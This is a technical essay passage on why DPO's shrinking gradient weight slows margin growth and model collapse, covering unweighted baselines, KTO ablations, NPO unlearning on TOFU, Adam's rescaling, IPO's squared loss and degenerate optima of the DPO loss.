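With α = 1, the baseline raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the other's, each with a gradient of magnitude 1, whatever their probabilities. This is the bracketed term of DPO's gradient, without the factor β · σ(−βΔ).

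A smaller α weakens the push on the logits, but the push still never stops. When the preferred token's probability is near 1 and the other's is near 0, the push settles at +α on the preferred token's logit and −α on the other's. A run with α = 0.05 is mostly supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completions, plus a push one twentieth as strong as at α = 1. The gradient on each pair has the same direction as DPO's only when α = 1.

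### The sentiment test

Rafailov and colleagues report quantitative results for this baseline on one task, writing film reviews with a positive tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews for one epoch, then had it complete 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens, four times each. A sentiment classifier ranked the four completions of each opening, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total. The evaluation used the same classifier's score as the true reward.

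The researchers tested the unlikelihood baseline with α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Including the other methods, there were 22 runs. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model on test prompts, and plotted one against the other. The upper edge of each method's points is its frontier, the most reward it obtained at a given KL divergence. DPO had a higher reward than every other method, including the unlikelihood baseline, at every KL value.

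That result is about efficiency, and a method can obtain less reward per nat of divergence and still write readable reviews. Rafailov and colleagues do not mention collapse in this test, and their later statement that the baseline fails on "more complex problems" implies that it worked on this one. However, the measurements might not have revealed a collapse. A sentiment classifier might well give a high score to a review that repeats one enthusiastic word, in which case only a large KL divergence would reveal the problem.

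The runs were evaluated "until convergence", but it is unclear what that means for the baseline with α = 1, because its objective can increase without limit. Such a run stops only because the learning rate decays, the numbers saturate or somebody ends it. The stopping point would have affected how far the policy drifted.

### Two summaries

The evidence of actual degeneration comes from another task, TL;DR summarization, in which the model writes a short summary of a Reddit post. An appendix to the DPO paper shows two outputs of the unlikelihood baseline. For a post about a girlfriend who did not answer text messages, the output begins with "girl", repeats "when" about a hundred times, and eventually mixes in the fragment "UB". For a post about an accident at a funeral, the output starts with a few relevant words about an old woman tripping, then also turns into a string of "when".

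The two outputs leave little doubt that this model had collapsed, because Rafailov and colleagues sampled them at temperature 1.0, which draws each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Repetition is common when a program always picks the most probable token, as in Welleck and colleagues' experiments, but random sampling usually breaks the loop. To produce "when" a hundred times in a row at this temperature, the model must have given it almost all of the probability at nearly every step. At 95% per step, such a run would happen about once in 170 attempts, and at 99% about once in three.

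The printed samples give little evidence of how often the objective leads to degeneration. Rafailov and colleagues write that the baseline "produces generally meaningless responses", and they left it out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons for that reason. They don't report a rate of degeneration or how many samples they read, and they print no examples for dialogue.

The paper's appendix also lists a learning rate, batch size and optimizer for DPO, but the paper doesn't report the value of α used for the two summaries, the number of training steps, or whether earlier checkpoints were readable. The objective has no minimum, so the outcome depends on these details. A run could produce a useful model after 200 steps and a degenerate one after 2,000, and readers can't tell whether a smaller α or an earlier stop would have prevented the degeneration.

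The learning rate is a lesser concern. Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, the baseline's first steps would be four times as large as DPO's at β = 0.5, the DPO paper's setting for summarization. The paper's default optimizer, RMSprop, cancels most of this difference, as AdamW would.

A deeper limitation is that the baseline drops the reference model along with the weight. Rafailov and colleagues report no test of the weight alone. Such a test would give every pair the same coefficient but keep the model close to the reference model in some other way, for instance with an explicit penalty on the KL divergence. If the resulting model stayed fluent, that would suggest that closeness to the reference model prevents collapse, and that DPO's weight is one of several ways to maintain it.

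### Unconstrained minimization as the cause

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the meaningless summaries to "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*", which is a broader explanation than the missing weight. A shrinking weight constrains the minimization, but so does Welleck and colleagues' loss, which has a minimum at p = 0, and so would a penalty on divergence. If the explanation is right, the unweighted model collapsed because nothing constrained the minimization, which leaves open whether it needed the weight or just some constraint.

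Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) develop the explanation further in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*. They observe that under the unweighted loss, the push to lower a dispreferred token's probability p is 1 − p, so it gets stronger as p falls, whereas the push to raise a probability weakens as p approaches 1. In their reading, DPO's weight limits this accelerating decrease. They state that models "quickly collapse" under the unweighted loss, citing the DPO paper.

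The acceleration they describe is modest. The downward push on a token's logit cannot exceed 1, and a token that starts at a probability of 5% already receives 0.95. When the preferred token competes in the same distribution, its gradient adds p, the rejected token's current probability, to that push, so the total is 1 throughout. The push from log p never fades, unlike that of a safer loss, and this would drive the logit down indefinitely even without acceleration.

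Mao and colleagues also built a loss that tests the broader explanation fairly well. Their Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss handles each completion separately, so it has no margin and no weight shared by a pair. For every token, the push is strongest when the policy's probability p equals the reference model's, and it shrinks in proportion to p below that point. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trained with BNF had results comparable to those of DPO and SimPO on two question-answering benchmarks. On WildBench, which ranks models by an Elo score, Gemma-2-9B reached 1186 with BNF and 1181 with both DPO and SimPO. A model can evidently learn from dispreferred completions without a pairwise weight, as long as something else makes the push shrink. BNF does use the reference model, so it does not settle whether a model could learn with neither a pairwise weight nor a reference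 model.

Tuan and Wang analyse another loss with this property, that of ExMATE, an earlier method for dialogue models. ExMATE penalizes a bad completion's probability, averaged over its tokens, instead of its log probability. For a one-token completion with probability p, the gradient with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches zero.

Other evidence comes from cases where DPO keeps its weight but the weight hardly changes. Mao and colleagues argue that this happens with mathematical preference data, where the two answers often differ by very few tokens. In their example, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the reference model had rated the two equally, the margin would be 2.8 nats, and at β = 0.1 the weight would still be 0.43. DPO therefore behaves much like the unweighted objective on such pairs, and they attribute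 the training collapses that others have reported with DPO on mathematics to this. The collapses are consistent with their theory, but having weights near 1/2 is only one of the ways these datasets differ from others.

### Later tests of a constant weight

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with the weight in DPO's gradient replaced by a constant and a separate term keeping the model close to the reference model. The closest is an ablation in *KTO* (2024), the paper on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. KTO learns from single completions labelled desirable or undesirable. For each completion, it computes the log ratio between the policy and the reference model, subtracts a reference point (an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models), and passes the result through a value function, by default the logistic function σ. The slope of the value function acts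 as the weight on the completion. With σ, the weight is greatest when the log ratio equals the reference point and falls on both sides.

One variant replaces σ with the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, so the weight is constant and the reference model drops out of the gradient, as it does in the DPO paper's baseline. Each preference pair in the training data was split into a desirable and an undesirable example, with equal coefficients. Over a whole pass through the data, the gradients therefore sum to a constant multiple of the unweighted objective's gradient with α = 1.

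Another variant uses log σ, whose slope is a logistic function of the same shape as DPO's weight. A third keeps σ but removes the reference model. All were trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, starting from Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives percentages on four benchmarks: multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, BBH).

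| Training | Weight | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| DPO | shrinks with the margin | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default | shrinks on both sides | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO with log σ | same shape as DPO's | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| KTO without reference model | shrinks on both sides | 57.5 | 47.5 | 29.5 | 51.6 |
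| KTO with identity | constant | 57.3 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 6.1 |

*KTO* calls the last figure a "total collapse in BBH performance". To assess DPO's weighting, it is better to compare the constant-weight variant with the log σ variant than with the default, because the log σ variant has DPO's kind of weight. BBH falls from 43.2 with log σ to 6.1 with constant weight, while the other three scores drop by less than two points each.

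The constant weight did serious harm on one benchmark and little on the others, which differs from the collapse in the two Reddit summaries. A model that wrote only "when" would score zero on GSM8K, which requires reasoning in text to reach a number. This model got 42% right, slightly more than the starting model or DPO. We can't tell from the BBH score alone whether it wrote nonsense on those tasks or gave readable answers in a format that exact-match scoring rejected. BBH scores were also very sensitive to other settings. Halving the coefficient on desirable completions in default KTO lowered the score from 52.6 to 30.5, but the constant-weight model's 6.1 is still far below anything else in the ablation.

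The variant without a reference model helps separate the effect of the shrinking weight from that of the reference model. It scored 51.6 on BBH with the shrinking weight, while the run with neither the weight nor a reference model scored 6.1. This suggests that the shrinking weight did more than the reference model to prevent the damage. However, the variant also gave desirable completions 1.75 times the coefficient of undesirable ones, which by itself weakens the push against undesirable completions, much as an α of 0.57 would.

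Image generators provide some evidence about what happens when the weight stops shrinking above zero. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, argue that DPO's weight decays too quickly for these models, which need many small updates to refine details. They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that falls from 0.5 at zero margin to a constant floor η. With η = 0.01, the line reaches the floor at a scaled margin of about 2.5, where DPO's weight is still 0.08. DPO's weight drops below 0.01 after a margin of 4.6 and continues to shrink. Under Linear-DPO, every well-separated pair keeps a weight of 0.01 for the rest of training.

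Li and colleagues varied η and scored the images with PickScore, a model that predicts which of two images people would choose. A small floor improved the score, with 0.01 working best, but too high a floor led to over-optimization and worse images. This is roughly what one would expect if the damage depends on both the strength of the permanent push that the floor creates and the length of training. It is uncertain how far this applies to text. Their models learn by reducing squared errors instead of assigning probabilities to tokens, and their reference model slowly follows the policy during training, so the margin does not measure the total change since the start.

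## How a shrinking weight slows collapse

The experiments on text don't show how much of DPO's stability comes from its weight, but a calculation for the smallest possible case shows how much the weight slows the margin's growth. In that case, the margin grows in proportion to training time under the unweighted objective, but only with the logarithm of training time under DPO.

### Two completions with one logit each

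Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, y_w and y_l, and the model's only parameters are their logits, a_w and a_l. As with two competing tokens, the unweighted objective pushes a_w up and a_l down with a constant gradient of magnitude 1 on each logit, so every training step adds the same amount to the margin.

It helps to treat training as continuous and to choose the unit of time t so that the unweighted objective adds 1 nat per unit. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, write down the matching equation for DPO. The push is the same, but the coefficient β · σ(−βΔ) multiplies it:

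dΔ/dt = β · σ(−βΔ) = β / (1 + e^(βΔ))

To solve this, let u = e^(βΔ). By the chain rule, du/dt = βu · dΔ/dt = β²u / (1 + u). Separating the variables gives (1 + 1/u) du = β² dt, and integrating gives u + log u = β²t + C. The margin starts at zero, so u starts at 1 and C is 1:

e^(βΔ) + βΔ = β²t + 1

Late in training the exponential dominates the left side, and the margin is roughly (1/β) · log(β²t).

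For a fair comparison, the unweighted objective should start with the same coefficient as DPO, β/2. This amounts to fixing the weight at 1/2, and the margin is then βt/2. With β = 0.1, the two formulas give:

| Time t | Margin under DPO (nats) | DPO's weight by then | Margin with the weight fixed at 1/2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 0.39 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.010 | 500 |
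| 100,000 | 69 | 0.0010 | 5,000 |

At first the two runs hardly differ. Later, every additional 23 nats of margin cuts DPO's weight to a tenth, so the next 23 nats take ten times as long. Reaching a margin of 100 nats takes 2,000 units of time with the fixed weight and 2.2 million with DPO's.

Supervised fine-tuning on y_w alone slows down in the same way. With two completions that start out equally probable, log π(y_w) equals log σ(Δ), which is the DPO objective with β = 1. The margin reaches only 11.5 nats after 100,000 units of time. Logarithmic growth is thus normal for a loss of this kind, and the unweighted objective is the exception. At the usual values of β, DPO slows down later than fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues compare how quickly the two methods lower p, the probability of y_l. As p falls, fine-tuning lowers it at a rate proportional to p², while DPO's rate is proportional to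 p for as long as its weight stays well above zero.

The two-logit model cannot degenerate. If the completions start out equally probable, y_l has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion at a margin of 22 nats, and further growth has no noticeable effect. In a real network, the parameters that raise this margin also help to produce every other text. Raising the margin by hundreds of nats takes large parameter changes, which can damage the rest of the model's output. The calculation therefore describes how fast the margin grows, but experiments are needed to find out how much growth is possible before that damage occurs.

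### The growth law on real models

Xu and colleagues tested the law on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small matrices added to it, on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each problem had a correct and an incorrect solution. With β = 0.1, the DPO margin reached 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps. They also trained the same model with IPO, whose squared loss has a target margin, here 5 nats. The IPO margin oscillated near that target.

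The same contrast appeared in six other models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. DPO margins ended between 204 and 629 nats, and IPO margins between 0.5 and 7.2. The paper gives the length of these runs as 1,000 steps in one place and 3,000 in another. When Qwen3-8B was trained on other data, its DPO margin reached 465 nats on the full MATH training set, 257 on grade-school problems and 160 on programming tasks, while its IPO margin stayed below 9 on all three. This is good evidence that DPO's margins keep growing far past the point where IPO's stop.

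The evidence that the growth is logarithmic is weaker. The formula fitted the main run with an R² of 0.85, but many formulas can fit a rising curve that well. Repeating the experiment with four random seeds gave margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 nats at step 1,000.

In a smaller experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model for 300 steps on 100 prompts with 2, 4, 8 or 16 completions each. A logarithmic curve fitted the margin better than a straight line for 4 and 16 completions, but a line fitted better for 8. They call the result "consistent with logarithmic growth but not conclusive", since each run had only six measurements. With two completions per prompt, the case closest to the theory, the margin rose 14-fold, from 11 nats at step 50 to 156 at step 300, which is faster than linear growth.

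Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to real training by replacing β with a constant they call β_eff. It was β/4.4 on the 500 problems and about β/1.9 on the full dataset. They fitted it once for each dataset size and then kept it for runs with deliberately mislabelled pairs, which gave similar values. But in another test, with a variant of SimPO on 60,000 pairs, the margins were more than 20 times what the formula predicts from β. There, β_eff would have to be far below β/4.4, although on MATH it had risen with the amount of data.

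There is also a gap between how they derive the constant and how they use it. In the derivation, β_eff is a factor in front of the weight, which changes the speed of training. In the predictions it replaces the β inside the logistic function. These have very different effects. If training runs c times faster, the solution becomes

e^(βΔ) + βΔ = cβ²t + 1

and the late margin increases by only log(c)/β. At β = 0.1, a thousandfold speed-up adds 69 nats.

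This makes such large measured margins hard to explain. The smallest final margin among the seven models is 204 nats, which gives a pair a weight of about one in a billion at β = 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, a pair could reach 204 nats by its own updates only if the same run with the weight fixed at 1/2 would have reached 3.6 billion nats. At 1,540 nats, the weight is below 10⁻¹⁵ even if β is divided by 4.4. Something other than the pair's own weighted updates must have raised these margins.

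One possible explanation is the effect of other pairs. Xu and colleagues show that in a shared network the margin of one pair grows by a sum over the whole dataset. Each term is the weight of some pair i times the overlap between the two pairs' brackets in the DPO gradient. The margin of a pair with almost no weight can therefore still grow because of pairs the model has not yet learned. This fits their measurements, in which the gradient's average length over the 2,000 steps was about 20 under DPO and about 1.5 under supervised fine-tuning, so some pairs must still have had substantial weights. The other possible explanation is the optimizer, AdamW, which rescales small gradients.

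A large margin alone does not mean that the model writes badly. On problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, the correlation between margin and accuracy was only about 0.13.

### Negative Preference Optimization

Research on unlearning offers a closer test of the weight, using actual text. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples, called the forget set. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which lowers log π_θ(y|x) on those examples with no limit and no weight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, report that gradient ascent often ends in "catastrophic collapse", in which the model's general abilities quickly drop to zero and it writes gibberish.

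Their alternative, NPO, is DPO with the preferred completion left out. Let R be the change in the log probability of an unwanted answer since the reference model, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). In DPO's margin, the term for y_w disappears and −R remains. With a scaling factor of 2/β, the loss is

L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−βR) = (2/β) · log(1 + e^(βR))

Differentiating with respect to R gives the weight on each example:

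W = 2e^(βR) / (1 + e^(βR)) = 2σ(βR)

This is twice DPO's weight. It equals 1 at the start, when R is zero, so the first NPO update is identical to the first gradient-ascent update. The weight falls as the answer becomes less probable. At β = 0.1, it is 0.24 after the log probability has dropped by 20 nats, 0.013 after 50 and 0.00009 after 100.

On a single example, the two methods always push in the same direction and differ only in weight. This makes the comparison cleaner than the one in the DPO paper, where α is unknown, but both comparisons remove the reference model along with the shrinking weight.

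Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem on how fast the two methods move away from the starting model. It applies to logistic regression with two classes, trained by plain gradient descent. The assumptions are:

- The forget set has no more examples than the model has parameters, and the examples' feature vectors are linearly independent.
- The vectors have lengths between two fixed positive bounds, and the initial parameters are bounded too.
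- The vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. With n examples, the inner product of any two may not exceed a constant divided by n.
- For NPO, the learning rate is at most 1.

Under these conditions, the model's distance from its starting point after t steps grows in proportion to t under gradient ascent and to the logarithm of t under NPO. In the proof, NPO moves the logit of each forgotten example by about (1/β) · log(1 + kt), for some constant k. The two-logit model follows the same growth law.

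This is unsurprising, because near-orthogonality lets each example evolve almost independently of the others. Sentences share grammar and vocabulary, so their gradients in a language model overlap much more. The theorem's distance also measures only how far the model's outputs have moved on the forget set, and excludes the damage to other outputs that defines a collapse.

Zhang and colleagues tested for such damage in a synthetic experiment with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. They trained a small classifier by plain gradient descent for 2,000 steps and compared it with one trained without the forget set. Under gradient ascent, the error on the examples to keep grew without levelling off, even when they added ordinary training on those examples. With NPO and the same addition, the error rose slowly and then stabilized. NPO's advantage did not come from a lower learning rate. They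 chose each method's rate by a search that required stable training, and NPO's was 10 times gradient ascent's in one setting and 500 times in the other.

### Unlearning fictitious authors

The test on language models used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all of them, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors in ten passes over the forget set. For comparison, they trained another model only on the authors to be kept.

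TOFU has two scores, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is the p-value from a test of whether the unlearned model and the comparison model treat right and wrong answers about the forgotten authors alike. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines nine measures of how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world.

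With 1% of the authors to forget, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply, with or without an added loss for retaining the other authors. At 5%, only the NPO methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with the retain loss both exceeded 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility, while gradient ascent peaked below 0.05 and then fell by many orders of magnitude. The results are averages over five random seeds.

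The retain loss directly trains the model to keep writing normal answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that it improved both scores. But it cannot explain the difference between the methods, because gradient ascent with the same retain loss still collapsed. Likewise, divergence from the original model on the forget set exploded under gradient ascent but levelled off under NPO.

With larger forget sets of 20% and 30%, NPO with the retain loss was again the only method with a forget quality above 0.05. At 50%, its forget quality dropped to about 0.001, but raising the coefficient of the retain loss to 5 brought it back above 0.05, with a utility above 0.55. At 90%, a coefficient of 12 had the same effect.

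Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the dispreferred one. DPO has the same kind of shrinking weight as NPO, but the model still overgeneralized from its pairs, typically by answering "I don't know" to common-sense questions as well.

### Limits of the slowing

Later work found that NPO often delays the loss of ability without preventing it. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, ran NPO on TOFU and saw the model's utility fall from 0.76 to 0.11. Their plot covers the task of forgetting 5% of TOFU's fictional authors, in which ten passes take only about 60 training steps. They also report that utility falls further with larger forget sets.

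They attribute this to NPO lowering the probability of every word in an unwanted answer, including words such as "the" and "is" that the model needs everywhere. To test this, they had ChatGPT-4 pick out the words that carried the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model became worse at predicting the ordinary words that the loss no longer targeted. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can make a word less probable by raising the logits of all the others, which distorts its predictions more widely. Their method lowers only the unwanted words' logits and trains the model to keep the ordinary words. It retained more utility at a similar forget quality.

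These results show a problem that the growth law does not cover. NPO's weight depends only on the log probability of the unwanted answer, so it does not respond to damage to other text. At β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.24 after that log probability has fallen by 20 nats, even if the fall has already damaged other text.

Fluent text from an unlearned model can also mislead readers about what the model has forgotten. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) describe a growing number of attacks that recover content after unlearning, and conclude that unlearning methods often hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

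### Small β and the return of the unweighted objective

The protection weakens as β shrinks. For any fixed R, NPO's weight 2σ(βR) approaches 1 as β approaches zero, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient of the whole loss then approaches that of gradient ascent. In their synthetic test, lowering β moved NPO's path between forgetting and retaining toward gradient ascent's path.

The loss starts at (2/β) · log 2 and cannot fall below zero, whereas the loss of gradient ascent has no lower limit. It can therefore fall by at most 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 1,386 at β = 0.001, and this maximum grows without bound as β approaches zero.

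DPO behaves the same way once its loss is divided by β, as in Kruzhilov's version, so that β affects only the shape of the weight. In the two-logit model, the equation is then dΔ/ds = σ(−βΔ), where s is the time in this version, and its solution is

e^(βΔ) + βΔ = βs + 1

The next table gives the margin at s = 1,000, when a weight fixed at 1/2 would have produced 500 nats.

| β | Margin at s = 1,000 (nats) |
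|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 218 |
| 0.001 | 443 |
| 0.0001 | 494 |
| limit of zero | 500 |

The weight begins to slow the margin's growth when the margin reaches about 1/β nats, where the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. That is 10 nats at β = 0.1 but 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. If a model degenerates once the margin on its training pairs exceeds 100 nats, the weight at β = 0.001 does almost nothing to prevent it.

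In ordinary DPO, a small β also shrinks every update, so a run at β = 0.001 may look safe only because it barely trains. Raising the learning rate to compensate removes that safety.

### What Adam does to the slowing

The growth law assumes plain gradient descent, in which a gradient 100 times smaller produces a step 100 times smaller. Adam and its variant AdamW partly cancel such differences in scale. If m is a running average of a parameter's recent gradients and v a running average of their squares, the step is

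η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division by √v, Zhang and colleagues call AdamW "scale-invariant". If the weights of all pairs shrank together, Adam could then enlarge the steps again and undo part of the slowing.

Xu and colleagues, who trained with AdamW, discuss the problem in an appendix. For a single pair, Adam multiplies the right side of the margin equation by a factor that is always positive. A positive factor cannot turn growth into decline or create a new resting point, so the DPO margin still grows and the IPO margin still settles at its target. They concede that the factor can change the speed, including the constant in front of the logarithm, and say that β_eff absorbs this change, but they maintain that DPO's growth stays slower than linear.

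That last claim does not follow from the factor being positive. If Adam fully cancelled the size of the gradient, the factor would be proportional to 1/(β · σ(−βΔ)). Multiplying the DPO equation by this factor makes dΔ/dt constant, so Δ would grow linearly, as it does under the unweighted objective.

How close Adam comes to full cancellation depends on how long v retains past gradients. The following argument is a deduction from the update rule for a single pair, and neither paper tests it. With the common setting, each step multiplies v by 0.999 and adds 0.001 times the new squared gradient. Even if the gradient vanished, √v would fall by only 0.05% per step. While the gradient shrinks faster than that, √v still reflects the larger past gradients, so the steps get smaller. In the long run, the gradient therefore cannot keep shrinking by more than about 0.05% per step. At large margins the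 gradient is proportional to e^(−βΔ), so βΔ can rise by at most about 0.0005 per step.

This limits the margin's steady growth to 0.0005/β, or 0.005 nats per step at β = 0.1. Over 2,000 steps, that adds at most about 10 nats to the logarithmic growth, but over 100,000 steps it could add 500. If the optimizer averaged over about 100 steps instead of 1,000, the limit would be ten times higher. With Adam, the margin would therefore grow slowly but linearly until the gradients became small compared with ε, after which growth would become logarithmic again.

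By this estimate, Adam's forgetting contributed little to the 1,540 nats that Qwen3-8B reached in 2,000 steps. Updates from pairs the model had not yet learned are a more likely cause. Adam may have amplified those updates too, because an occasional large gradient produces a larger step once most gradients in a run are small.

Adam can restore the size of the combined step, but it doesn't change the balance between the pairs in a batch. The risk is therefore greatest late in a long run on easy data, when every pair has a small weight and none dominates.

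The TOFU runs were too short for AdamW's rescaling to matter much. Forgetting 10% of the authors took about 125 steps, so with the common setting v was close to a plain average of all squared gradients since the start. Suppose the gradient drops to a tenth of its initial size after 20 steps. At step 60, √v is 58% of the initial gradient, and the step is 17% of its full size, compared with 10% under plain gradient descent. Most of the slowing remains, which fits the stability Zhang and colleagues observed.

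## Why the weight never reaches zero

DPO's weight, σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)), is positive at every finite margin Δ. Updates on a well-learned pair become very small, but they keep pushing its margin up. If the network can satisfy every preference label at once, it can always lower the loss further by raising the margins. At β = 0.1, the loss on a pair is 0.0067 at a margin of 50 nats and 0.000045 at 100 nats. No finite margin brings it to zero, so the loss has no minimum for training to reach. Logistic regression behaves the same way when its features separate the two classes perfectly, because larger coefficients always improve the fit.

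On a computer, rounding does eventually set the weight to zero. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and at β = 0.1 the weight falls to that value at a margin of about 1,030 nats.

The DPO gradient also keeps pushing down the probability of y_l when it is already very low, as Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*. Even a dispreferred completion that the reference model would almost never generate starts with a weight of 1/2.

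### Deterministic preferences and the KL penalty

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) objects that the KL penalty in DPO's derivation weakens as preferences become deterministic.

Their example has two completions, y and y′. Let p be the probability that a labeller prefers y. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is then log(p/(1 − p)), and the optimal policy has the margin

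Δ* = (1/β) · log( p / (1 − p) )

| Labellers who prefer y | Reward gap | Optimal margin at β = 0.1 (nats) | Optimal margin at β = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 69 | 6.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

As long as some labellers disagree, a tenfold increase in β cuts the optimal margin to a tenth. When they all agree, the reward gap is infinite and stays infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy gives y′ a probability of zero however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also find it undesirable that small increases in agreement near certainty add so much reward. Going from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds as much reward as going from 50% to 91%.

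Unanimity is common in real datasets because they contain few labels per pair. If 80% of labellers prefer y, three of them will all choose y about half the time. A single label is always unanimous, so a pair that would have an optimal margin of 14 nats with many labels has an infinite optimal margin with only one.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the reward model that best fits unanimous labels would assign infinite rewards. In practice, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits and its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference model during training. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

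### The squared loss of IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses the preference probability itself as the reward. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward gap stays finite even when every annotator prefers the same response.

In the two-completion example, suppose the policy's answer competes against one drawn at random from y and y′. If every labeller prefers y, then y beats y′ and ties with itself, for an average of 0.75. The average for y′ is 0.25. The gap is 0.5, so the optimal margin is 0.5/β, or 1/(2β). For recorded pairs, IPO minimizes the squared distance from this target:

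L_IPO = ( Δ − 1/(2β) )²

The coefficient on the bracket, which for DPO is β · σ(−βΔ), becomes

−dL_IPO/dΔ = 1/β − 2Δ

IPO's coefficient is zero at the target margin and negative above it, so when a margin overshoots, the update reverses and raises y_l relative to y_w until the margin comes back down. The table gives the DPO and IPO coefficients at β = 0.1 as multiples of their starting values.

| Margin Δ (nats) | DPO | IPO |
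|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 50 | 0.013 | −9 |

IPO's coefficient has no upper limit on misordered pairs, whereas DPO's can at most double from its initial value. A few badly misordered pairs can therefore dominate an IPO batch.

In real training, IPO's margins stay near the target. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5 nats and measured margins of 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9. The last margin is nearly twice its target, which they attribute to measurement noise. With a target of 5, IPO's margins ranged only from 4.9 to 7.1 across the same four random seeds under which DPO's varied widely.

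A finite margin does not guarantee that the policy stays near the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has only one minimum, but their proof assumes comparisons among all the completions that the reference model can produce. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also works with a complete table of preferences. Real datasets compare a tiny fraction of the possible completions, and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO's regularization fails for this reason. For each pair, the loss fixes only the ratio between the two probabilities, so at β = 0.1 it is exactly zero even if the log-probability of y_w has fallen 20 nats below its reference value and that of y_l has fallen 25.

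### Degenerate optima of the DPO loss

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) examines which policies minimize the DPO loss. It assumes a finite set of pairs in which no completion appears twice, and a policy with a separate parameter for every completion, so each pair's margin can change independently. The loss on a pair approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity, so every global minimizer must have infinite margins, whatever the value of β. According to the paper, β can slow the approach to this solution but "cannot alter the final destination".

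An infinite margin requires only that π_θ(y_l) = 0 and π_θ(y_w) > 0. Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy is a global minimizer exactly when it meets both conditions for every preference pair. Such a policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data.

A finite example shows how little the loss constrains the probability of y_w. Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of y_w and y_l. One policy assigns 0.9 to y_w and 9 × 10⁻²⁸ to y_l. Another assigns only 0.001 to y_w, 10⁻³⁰ to y_l, and the remaining 99.9% to other text. Both have a margin of 62 nats and, at β = 0.1, a loss of 0.002.

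The theorem shows that bad optima exist, but not that training reaches them. With a single pair and a separate logit for each completion, gradient descent raises the logit of y_w and lowers that of y_l, so y_w ends up with almost all the probability. Training can produce a bad outcome only if completions share parameters.

Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently from the same distribution. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally probable at first. The preferred response y_w is "the cat sat", and the rejected response y_l is "the dog sat". The shared words cancel in the DPO gradient, so each step raises the logit of "cat" and lowers that of "dog" by the same amount. The probability of "the cat sat" rises from 1.6% to a peak of 2.2%, then falls. At a margin of 10 nats it is 0.004%, and the model writes "cat cat cat"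 96% of the time.

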